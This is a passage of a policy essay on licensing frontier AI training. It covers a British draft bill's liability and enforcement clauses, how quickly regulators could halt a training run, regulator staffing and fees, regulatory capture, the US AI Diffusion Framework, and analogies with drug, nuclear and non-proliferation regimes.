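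Prison may deter executives even if the company could afford the fine. Under clause 22, anyone partly responsible for the company's offence counts as having committed it. To escape liability, a person must show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known about the offence, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Even an engineer who knew nothing would have to prove that they took those steps. That is a heavy burden for a junior employee facing a possible life sentence, and it might lead good safety researchers to work elsewhere.

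Severe penalties can also discourage honest reports of accidents. The draft tries to prevent this by requiring a self-reporting scheme for developers who took prescribed precautions, with reduced liability for people who help to expose others. The minister has six months after royal assent to create the scheme, but the offences take effect after three months. A company that discovered a problem in the fourth month might reasonably say nothing until it knew what protection it would get. Parliament should bring the scheme and the offences into force on the same day.

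### Stopping a 100-day run before it ends

A penalty comes too late if the model itself is dangerous. Suppose a firm secretly begins the 100-day run on 20,000 H100s. In the slow procedure below, its cloud provider sends returns every 90 days, and officials need a court's permission to stop the run. In the fast procedure, the provider sends logs every week, and officials can order the run to stop before going to court. The waiting times are illustrative.

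| Step | Slow procedure | Fast procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the next return or log | 45 days | 4 days |
| Questions to the firm | 14 days | None before entry |
| Arrange and begin the inspection | 7 days | 1 day |
| Examine the evidence | 14 days | 3 days |
| Obtain an order | 21 days | Same day |
| Total | 101 days | 8 days |

Under the slow procedure, the order arrives the day after training finishes. Under the fast one, it arrives when the firm has completed 8 per cent of the run, or about 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Each step in the slow procedure is reasonable by the standards of normal administration, but together they take too long to stop this firm's run.

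Courts can act faster than the times assumed in the table. An English judge can grant an urgent injunction on the day of the application, sometimes without hearing the other side. A US federal court can issue a temporary restraining order on similar terms, usually for up to 14 days. Officials lose more time collecting evidence that would persuade a judge than waiting for the court to act. The regulator should therefore arrange in advance for standard forms, on-call technical witnesses and a judge familiar with the subject.

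The regulator would also have less time to act against a larger cluster. A firm with 100,000 H100s could finish the same run in 20 days. If the regulator took eight days to respond, the firm would already have done 40 per cent of the training, about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. For clusters of that size, the regulator would need automatic logs or an inspector permanently on site.

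A regulator that acts fast will sometimes make mistakes. A mistaken 14-day stop would cost the firm about $13 million in idle chips, and a mistaken six-month emergency direction about $175 million. A fair rule would let the regulator stop a run immediately, but the order would lapse after 14 days unless a tribunal confirmed it. The state could also compensate a firm that had declared its run honestly and was harmed by an official error. The British draft provides neither safeguard.

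Officials must then check that the firm has obeyed. The 20,000 chips draw about 25 megawatts, so the site's electricity meter should show a sharp fall. If the firm was using only part of a larger data centre, an engineer would need to disconnect the relevant racks or watch their network traffic. ControlAI's draft also requires the government to rehearse its emergency plans, including faster suspension and preservation notices, every six months. This is a good provision because officials should practise shutting down a large cluster before they have to do it in an emergency.

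### Hiring people who could work for AI companies

A large budget will not attract testers if civil-service rules hold down their pay. The AI Security Institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year. American AI companies have offered comparable specialists basic salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 or more, plus shares.

Raising the pay of 40 testers from £145,000 to £300,000 would cost £6.2 million a year, less than a tenth of the Institute's budget. A government can afford that, but it may find it awkward to pay a 28-year-old researcher more than the head of their department. Exempting the regulator from civil-service pay scales would solve most of the problem, as financial regulators in several countries have shown. Higher salaries would still not match the shares that AI companies offer, so the regulator should also offer early access to models, interesting work and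 short contracts for academics.

Staff hired from AI companies would bring recent experience, but they might own shares in a firm they had to judge, or want to work there again. They should sell such shares and stay off cases involving a former employer. A waiting period before they return to such a firm would also help. A long one would deter applicants, so the regulator might pay part of their salary while they wait.

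### Keeping secrets and using outside testers

The regulator's staff would see unreleased models, security weaknesses and the locations of chips. Testing models at the developer's site reduces the risk of leaks, as does giving each official access to only one part of a case. Systems holding test questions should have no internet connection, and two people should have to approve any export of data.

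Clause 25 of the British draft is too broad. It lets inspectors demand electronic information in a form they can take away. Read literally, this could include model weights. The terabyte of weights in the earlier example would fit on a drive the size of a pack of cards. The clause should exclude weights unless a court orders their removal as evidence. Clause 37 limits what officials may do with confidential information, but the bill sets no specific penalty for an official who leaks it.

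Outside evaluators could provide expertise that the regulator cannot hire. On 30 November Burnham proposed that independent experts check developers' risk management, possibly from inside the laboratories. Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since some details could help competitors or attackers, but a regulator cannot rely on a report if the company being examined decides which parts the regulator can read.

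The law should give the regulator the complete report and let the company request cuts only to the public version. Clause 25 already permits the minister to appoint outsiders to operate and test a model during an inspection. These evaluators would use the state's right of access, so they would not need the company's permission. The regulator should choose and pay them, and repeat a sample of their tests itself, because a busy contractor can make mistakes or cut corners.

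### Charging the industry

The British draft does not provide for fees, so taxpayers would cover the whole cost. Suppose the 200-person regulator spends £30 million a year on staff, at £150,000 each including overheads, and £20 million on secure buildings and computing. If 20 applicants shared the £50 million equally, each would pay £2.5 million, or about $3.3 million. A fixed fee of that size would be a much greater burden on small developers, because it is 3.5 per cent of the cost of the $96 million run but 24 per cent of the cost of a run of 10^25 FLOP.

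The US Food and Drug Administration charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug application, and fees have paid for extra reviewers since the 1990s. In return, the agency agreed to targets for how quickly it would respond. A similar arrangement for AI training permits could reduce delays, but it could also make officials reluctant to ask for more time when an application worried them.

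An annual charge on registered chips would be fairer and more predictable. If a country had 500,000 H100-equivalents on its register, charging £100 for each would raise the full £50 million. Renting out one chip all year at $2 an hour brings in about $17,500, so the charge would be less than 1 per cent of that income. Universities and owners of a few chips could be exempt. The regulator would also receive the money whether it approved or refused a training run. Fines should go to the treasury, so that officials have no financial reason to prefer a prosecution to a quick correction.

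## Preventing authorised firms from becoming privileged operators

A charge on registered chips would spread the cost of funding the regulator fairly, but each developer would still pay for its own lawyers, tests and secure buildings. Large firms can afford these more easily than small ones. Permit holders can also gain an advantage by shaping the rules, holding scarce permits or chips, or working for a government that exempts itself and its contractors.

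### Costs that do not shrink with the project

Suppose, for illustration, that complying with a permit scheme costs $20 million per project, whatever its size. That is 2 per cent of a $1 billion project but 20 per cent of a $100 million one. The larger firm could also reuse its secure building and legal team for its next model. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) notes that compliance costs can paradoxically reinforce concentration.

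High chip prices keep far more rivals from competing with the largest developers than paperwork does. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study based on interviews with policy experts, an economist saw little sense in worrying that regulation would shut out rivals when one training run could cost a billion dollars.

That is less true of firms slightly behind the leaders. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million at the rental price used earlier. If methods improve sixfold a year, a competitor could match the result a year later for about $23 million. A $20 million compliance cost would almost double that. The burden would therefore fall most heavily on the firms most likely to compete on price.

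Delay has a similar effect. An established company can sell its existing models while it waits for a permit, but a start-up with nothing to sell has to pay its staff out of investors' money.

### Who shapes the rules

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms support strict rules because the rules keep out competitors. Critics of AI licensing usually have this account in mind.

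In most of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held in early 2024, experts worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none at all. Only three experts discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them thought that developers were not yet trying to build barriers to entry because their products were not yet successful businesses. That reason has weakened as the largest developers' revenues have grown.

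Newer companies lobby for favours too. Two interviewees independently mentioned Mistral, a French start-up. Cédric O, a co-founder and former senior French official, lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, also found more pressure against regulation than for it. They searched 100 articles about the negotiations over the AI Act and three international AI summits for 27 patterns of corporate influence, and found 249 cases. Claims such as "regulation stifles innovation" were among the most common. Because journalists write about what they consider newsworthy, these counts show which tactics journalists report, not how often companies use them or whether they work.

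Companies might also overwhelm officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea on 2,664 comments about AI that organisations and individuals had sent to American agencies. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. A small cluster of organisations made more than half of all self-citations.

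This counts against the idea that companies dominate the evidence in public consultations. It shows little about their influence elsewhere, because companies can also make their case in private meetings. Groups that submit more evidence also do not necessarily have more influence. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research finding that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had a disproportionate effect on final rules.

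The evidence on AI suggests that regulatory capture is more likely to produce weak regulation than excessive regulation, but most of it comes from debates about whether to regulate at all. Once a permit scheme exists, a company that already has a permit may want later permits to be harder to get. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought that large companies might try to have their existing practices written into law. This would add little to their own costs, while their competitors would have to catch up.

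*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because it changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials depend on those companies for expertise. Capture can happen without bribery. For example, an official who has only seen safety testing at three large laboratories may honestly conclude that safe testing requires a large laboratory.

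### What happened in medicines and nuclear power

Since 1962, US law has required drug companies to prove that a new medicine works. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half, and he attributed most of the decline to the law. His critics replied that many of the missing drugs would have been useless, and that introductions had also declined in other countries.

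Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that American drug regulation had greatly reduced the research productivity of smaller firms. Larger firms suffered a modest reduction, but they more than made up for it with extra sales because they had fewer competitors. Critics of AI permits predict a similar effect.

A regulator that favours large firms has not necessarily been captured by them. In 2004, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter showed with a mathematical model that an impartial agency can still favour older and larger companies, because it knows more about them and needs less time to trust their applications. If the same happened with AI permits, the regulator would have to spend more effort learning about newcomers, since replacing its officials would not help.

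A 1984 change to American drug approval helped new manufacturers and buyers. Before then, companies that wanted to sell a cheap copy of a newer drug usually had to repeat the original maker's expensive trials. The Hatch-Waxman Act let them rely on those trials if they showed that their copy delivered the same drug to the body in the same way. Generic drugs rose from about 19 per cent of American prescriptions in 1984 to about 90 per cent in recent years. Approval also lets a pharmacist buy from an unfamiliar manufacturer without testing its pills.

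An AI regulator could do something similar by sharing its tests and accepting earlier results for unchanged parts of a model. If this halved the $20 million compliance cost, the burden on the $100 million project would fall from 20 to 10 per cent. The saving would be limited because the regulator would need to keep some tests secret, and a new combination of familiar parts could still be dangerous.

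Nuclear licensing shows how large fixed costs can become. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its design and application for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission certified the design in 2023, but the customers for the first planned plant cancelled it that year because of rising costs. Certification would have allowed later buyers to use the design without arguing about its basic safety again, but only a company that can raise half a billion dollars could offer them that benefit. An AI developer would get less from such a certificate, since it may replace its model within months.

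### The AI Diffusion Framework

A government can also create privileged operators through export controls. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule for AI chips and the weights of advanced models. Buyers based in the United States and 18 allied countries could get chips at home largely without restriction, while countries under an American arms embargo could get almost none. For the remaining 150 or so countries, the limits depended on the buyer.

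| Buyer in the middle group of countries | Limit, in H100-equivalents | Possible training in 100 days, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Any customer, without a licence | About 1,700 a year | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| All other ordinary buyers in one country, combined | 50,000 through 2027 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Company with national status | 320,000 in one country over two years | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| Company with universal status and 3 million chips worldwide | 210,000 in any one country | 7.3 × 10^26 |

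The last column assumes 40 per cent utilisation, and the fleet of 3 million chips is illustrative. Universal status was open only to companies whose headquarters and ultimate parent were in the United States or an allied country. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), holders had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could install no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American holders also had to keep at least half in the United States.

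Because the limit was 7 per cent of a company's chips, universal status was worth more to larger companies. One with 3 million chips could install 210,000 in Brazil, more than four times the total allowed for all of Brazil's ordinary buyers. A company with 20,000 chips could install only 1,400 there, fewer than any customer could order in a year without a licence. The limit exceeded a country's ordinary allowance only for companies with more than 700,000 chips.

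In a single country, however, a local company with national status could have more chips than many American cloud companies. The advantage of universal status was mainly convenience, because one authorisation covered most of the world rather than one country. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) adds that companies with national status had to give the government a list of their customers, whereas those with universal status had to report only their stock of chips and similar information. Both kinds of applicant faced 19 requirements and needed approval from four government departments.

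Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis concluded that the Framework was "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) predicted that a "cartel of privileged companies" would grow close to the officials supervising it and persuade them to protect its position. It also predicted that new companies would struggle to enter the market and that the shortage of chips would raise prices.

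The U.S. government had other reasons to rely on large cloud companies. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) explains that officials feared Chinese customers would rent chips in third countries or buy them through shell companies. Officials had already spent months negotiating with G42, an Emirati company that sold its Chinese holdings, removed Huawei equipment and worked with Microsoft in exchange for Nvidia chips. They could not repeat this for every data centre, so they wanted a few trusted companies to control access to chips.

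The companies' reactions also complicate the charge of capture. Oracle's *America Last* (2025) attacked the rule even though it listed Oracle among the companies that could apply for universal status. eWeek reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised the limits on middle-group countries because customers there feared running short of American technology. These companies may have disliked the limits on their sales while welcoming their advantage over smaller rivals. But showing capture requires evidence that they influenced the rule, not just that some of them would have benefited from it.

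The United States deliberately sought a privileged position for itself. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) referred to "keeping frontier training at home" and set out the aim of having the world's AI run "on American rails". Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* inferred that the government hoped to make other countries dependent on American infrastructure before China could offer an alternative. Cloud companies were a means of creating that dependence.

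The Trump administration dropped the Framework in May 2025, before most companies had to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that the administration promised a formal notice and a replacement, but a year later BIS (2026) still described its position as a "non-enforcement policy". Nobody therefore knows from experience whether the Framework would have raised prices or kept out new companies.

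### American and local data centres under the November 2026 rule

Under the later rule on remote access, a data centre abroad needs a licence if it provides more than the permitted amount of computing to Chinese companies or others from embargoed countries, whether or not it is American-run.

Its second part does favour American owners. As Morrison Foerster explains, the licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries does not cover American-owned buyers if the seller reports the transaction. Suppose an American company and a Malaysian one each order 10,000 H100s for neighbouring sites in Johor, and the Malaysian company waits 90 days for its licence. At $2 per chip-hour, the Malaysian company could lose $43 million in rental income, and some of its customers might sign with the American company instead.

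The US government has a sensible reason for the distinction, since American courts can punish a parent company in California more easily than one in Kuala Lumpur. Johnson reported that the Commerce Secretary had also found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in the five countries. But ownership is a poor substitute for evidence about a particular site, since a careless American operator is exempt from the licence that a careful Malaysian one needs.

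A fairer rule would exempt any company, whoever owns it, that accepts location checks, unannounced inspections and American penalties. Foreign companies could post a bond that they would lose if chips disappeared. The rule would require officials to assess more companies, but it would also give them a reason to inspect American-owned sites.

The Commerce Department introduced the rule without inviting public comments, citing its powers under a 2018 export law. Speed can be necessary when advance notice would let smugglers stock up. In such cases, the government should set a date for reviewing the rule's effect on competition, because local companies have no chance to object beforehand.

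### Exemptions for governments and their contractors

Governments often exempt their own security work from regulation. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a permit scheme had a similar exemption, a contractor could train a model for a defence ministry without waiting for approval. Even if the model stayed secret, the contractor's engineers could use what they had learned in their next commercial product.

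The exemption should therefore cover a named project, and the company should need an ordinary permit before reusing the weights or methods. This would be difficult to enforce because engineers would remember the methods. Inspectors could at least require separate computers and keep the model's weights out of the commercial business.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* goes much further by proposing a public-private partnership between the United States and its allies. Manufacturers would sell the most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to it. Private developers could join the partnership, train smaller models or build on the partnership's models. The proposal does not formally ban private training of the largest models, but companies could hardly do it without suitable chips. The paper acknowledges that this would concentrate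 power further, from perhaps four leading projects to one.

### Why excluded states might defect

The same proposal includes an AI treaty modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Critics of such arrangements argue that an unequal restriction gives other states a reason to break it. The argument has four premises:

1. Some states allow themselves or their companies to build a technology that they deny to others.
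2. The technology gives its owners a large military or economic advantage.
3. The excluded states cannot be sure that the owners will share the benefits or refrain from using the advantage against them.
4. Some excluded states can obtain the technology anyway, at a cost lower than the loss they fear.

If all four are true, at least some excluded states have a reason to defect. They may still decide not to, because they value an ally's protection or fear sanctions.

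The fourth premise varies most between countries. China has its own chip industry and can train large models despite American controls. Most countries in the Framework's middle group had no comparable option in early 2025. The Carnegie Endowment noted that Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips. Brookings expected countries such as Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates to develop alternatives in response, but that would take years.

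An equal ban still leaves some reason to cheat. A state that successfully defects when nobody has the technology becomes its sole owner, and so gains much more than one that only catches up with countries that already have it. Equality makes a treaty more acceptable to states that fear being left behind, but it may increase the temptation for a state that wants to dominate. A ban on superintelligence avoids this problem only if leaders believe that building it would endanger their own country too.

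### What the nuclear treaty shows

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is openly unequal. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has not failed, which suggests that unequal treatment does not usually lead to defection. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, although many more could build them. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal and joined the treaty in 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons.

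The exceptions give the argument some support. India refused to join the treaty, calling it discriminatory, and tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. But India also had a hostile neighbour, China, which had tested a bomb in 1964. Pakistan then had a reason to match India. Israel never joined, and North Korea joined but later left. Fear of a particular enemy explains these cases at least as well as resentment of the five privileged states does.

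Resentment has weakened the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in other ways. Members failed to agree on a final document at the review conferences of 2015 and 2022. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. In 2008, the countries that control nuclear exports let India buy civilian nuclear technology, one of the main benefits of NPT membership, even though India had refused to join.

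An unequal AI treaty would probably be harder to maintain than the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Countries can have modern economies without nuclear weapons, but they may fear falling behind in most industries without advanced AI. Inspectors can also allow a nuclear reactor while forbidding a bomb, but the same AI model may help both a drug company and an army. Excluded countries would need access to useful models and guarantees that the owners would not cut them off. Those guarantees would be weak if the governments giving them also wanted the power to shut off chips remotely.

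### How many operators should there be?

Some supporters of strict control would accept a small group of privileged operators because inspectors could watch them more closely. If each developer needed a permanent team of ten inspectors, four developers would need 40 inspectors and forty would need 400, twice the staff of the whole regulator in the earlier estimate. Fewer sites would also give thieves fewer places to steal model weights.

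But each operator would become harder to punish. A government can suspend one of ten suppliers without much disruption, but it would hesitate to suspend the only company whose models run hospitals and ministries. Inspectors would also have fewer companies to compare, so they might mistake one developer's bad habits for technical necessities. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American frontier developers, and a well-funded regulator could supervise them all without pushing any out.

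Critics of licensing see any licence as a first step towards a cartel. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central regulator could serve particular economic interests even if nobody acts corruptly. It also observes that large technology companies have often exploited existing regulation instead of seeking new barriers. Smaller rivals may lack the money to do the same, and regulators won't hear objections from companies that never formed because of the rules.

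The criticism that authorisation creates privileged operators is strongest where the number of permits is limited. New York issued a fixed number of taxi medallions, and by 2014 some sold for more than $1 million. Driving also requires a licence, but this does not create a cartel, because anyone who passes the test can get one. Wherever safety allows, AI permits should likewise be available to any company that meets the requirements. If the authority concludes that safety requires limiting certain models to a few companies, it should explain why and review the limit regularly, because those companies will profit from the restriction.

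Defenders of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, object to permits that require developers to keep weights secret, however fair the application process is. Under such permits, small companies could build only on models that a larger company agreed to rent them, at a price it chose. Open weights also let outside researchers study a model without the developer's permission.

However, a stop order cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Open publication can also strengthen large companies. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* cites research which found that companies often use openness to improve their position, for instance by drawing developers to their other products.

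The AI Diffusion Framework exempted open models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if training them took more than 10^26 operations. This stopped officials from controlling capabilities that anyone could already get by downloading an open model, but it also let one developer loosen the rules for everyone by publishing a more powerful model. A safety permit system would need to require tests of the most capable models before their developers published them. Developers should be free to publish models whose measured danger is below a set level.

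### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Main advantage it reduces | Cost to enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition for everyone, including the state | Government exemptions, scarce permits | Secret state projects are the hardest to find |
| Published criteria | Favouritism | Companies may meet the wording but not the purpose |
| Permits that expire and cannot be sold | Hoarding | More applications to review |
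| Duties that rise with size | Fixed costs | Small but dangerous projects get less attention |
| Public access to compute | Scarce chips | More users to check |
| Independent appeal | Favouritism | Delay, and disclosure of evidence |
| Parliamentary oversight | Capture, misuse by ministers | Secrets reach more people |

A ban that covers the state must be enforceable against the state. Under clauses 11 and 16 of ControlAI's draft bill, the parts containing the ban and the monitoring duties bind the Crown. The part containing the powers to inspect and suspend has no such clause. British courts presume that an Act does not bind the Crown unless it does so expressly or by clear implication, so the Ministry of Defence could argue that inspectors had no right to enter its sites. Even if a court disagreed, the Home Secretary would have to send inspectors into another minister's department. The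 bill should bind the Crown throughout and give a security-cleared, independent inspector the right to enter government sites.

Published criteria should cover both what applicants must submit and how officials weigh the evidence. The Framework had a long list of requirements, but Brookings found it unclear how officials would decide who received universal status. The authority could publish the reasons for each decision, with secrets removed, so that newcomers could see why earlier applicants succeeded. It should keep a general power to refuse a dangerous project that meets every listed condition, and give reasons when it uses that power.

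Permits should not be "global and enduring", which is how the White House described universal status. A training permit should end with the training run. A company could get around a ban on selling permits by selling the whole business, so a change of ownership should trigger a new review. If the number of permits had to be limited, an auction would give the public some of their value, but it would favour the richest applicants. Reserving some permits for newcomers would reduce that problem, but the regulator would then have to supervise less experienced companies.

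A high size threshold reduces the regulatory pressure towards concentration, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argue. Clause 13 of the British draft instead requires the burden on a developer to be in proportion to the risk of improving a dangerous skill. A small firm building automated hacking tools could therefore face heavier duties than a large one translating documents. This is better for safety, but the small firm may be unable to pay the costs.

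The state could cover part of those costs. If each developer paid 2 per cent of its project's cost and a full set of tests cost $20 million, the owner of a $100 million project would pay $2 million and taxpayers would pay the other $18 million. Ten such projects would cost the public $180 million. That is a large sum for a regulator with a £50 million budget, so legislators would have to decide how much to spend on competition.

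A permit is also of little use to a company that cannot get chips. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that competing applications may all depend on the same cloud provider or model. It supports public or shared computing facilities for universities, small firms, regulators and civil society groups, as long as the facilities allocate access transparently and do not repeat existing inequalities.

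Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. If each performed like an H100, it could do about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, enough for one run above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but less than a fifth of 10^26. It could support many smaller projects but not several competitors to the largest developers. Public compute would be relatively easy to inspect because the state would control the site. The body that allocates public compute should not also issue permits, because it might approve a project to keep its own machines busy.

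Appeals can also favour large companies, which can afford better lawyers. The tribunal should therefore have low fees, short deadlines and its own technical experts. It should also let competitors and public-interest groups challenge permits the authority has granted. Otherwise, the only appeals would come from companies asking for more lenient treatment. An appeal should not automatically restart a training run that the authority has stopped, since the model could become dangerous before the tribunal decides.

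The British draft would give Parliament some oversight. The Intelligence and Security Committee would see the full emergency plans, and ministers would publish an annual report on international risks. But the minister would not have to tell Parliament how many inspections or suspensions there had been, or which companies had been allowed to continue. An annual report with these figures, broken down by company size and government contracts, would help MPs spot favouritism. The committee could examine secret cases in private.

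Ministers and officials should also publish their meetings with AI companies. Birhane and colleagues recommend binding rules for contact between government and industry, drawing on efforts to limit the influence of tobacco, drug and oil companies. An AI regulator would still need some contact with AI companies, because they know things about their models that nobody else does. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society and funding AI research independently of industry. Officials could then seek independent advice when a company claimed that only its own methods were safe.
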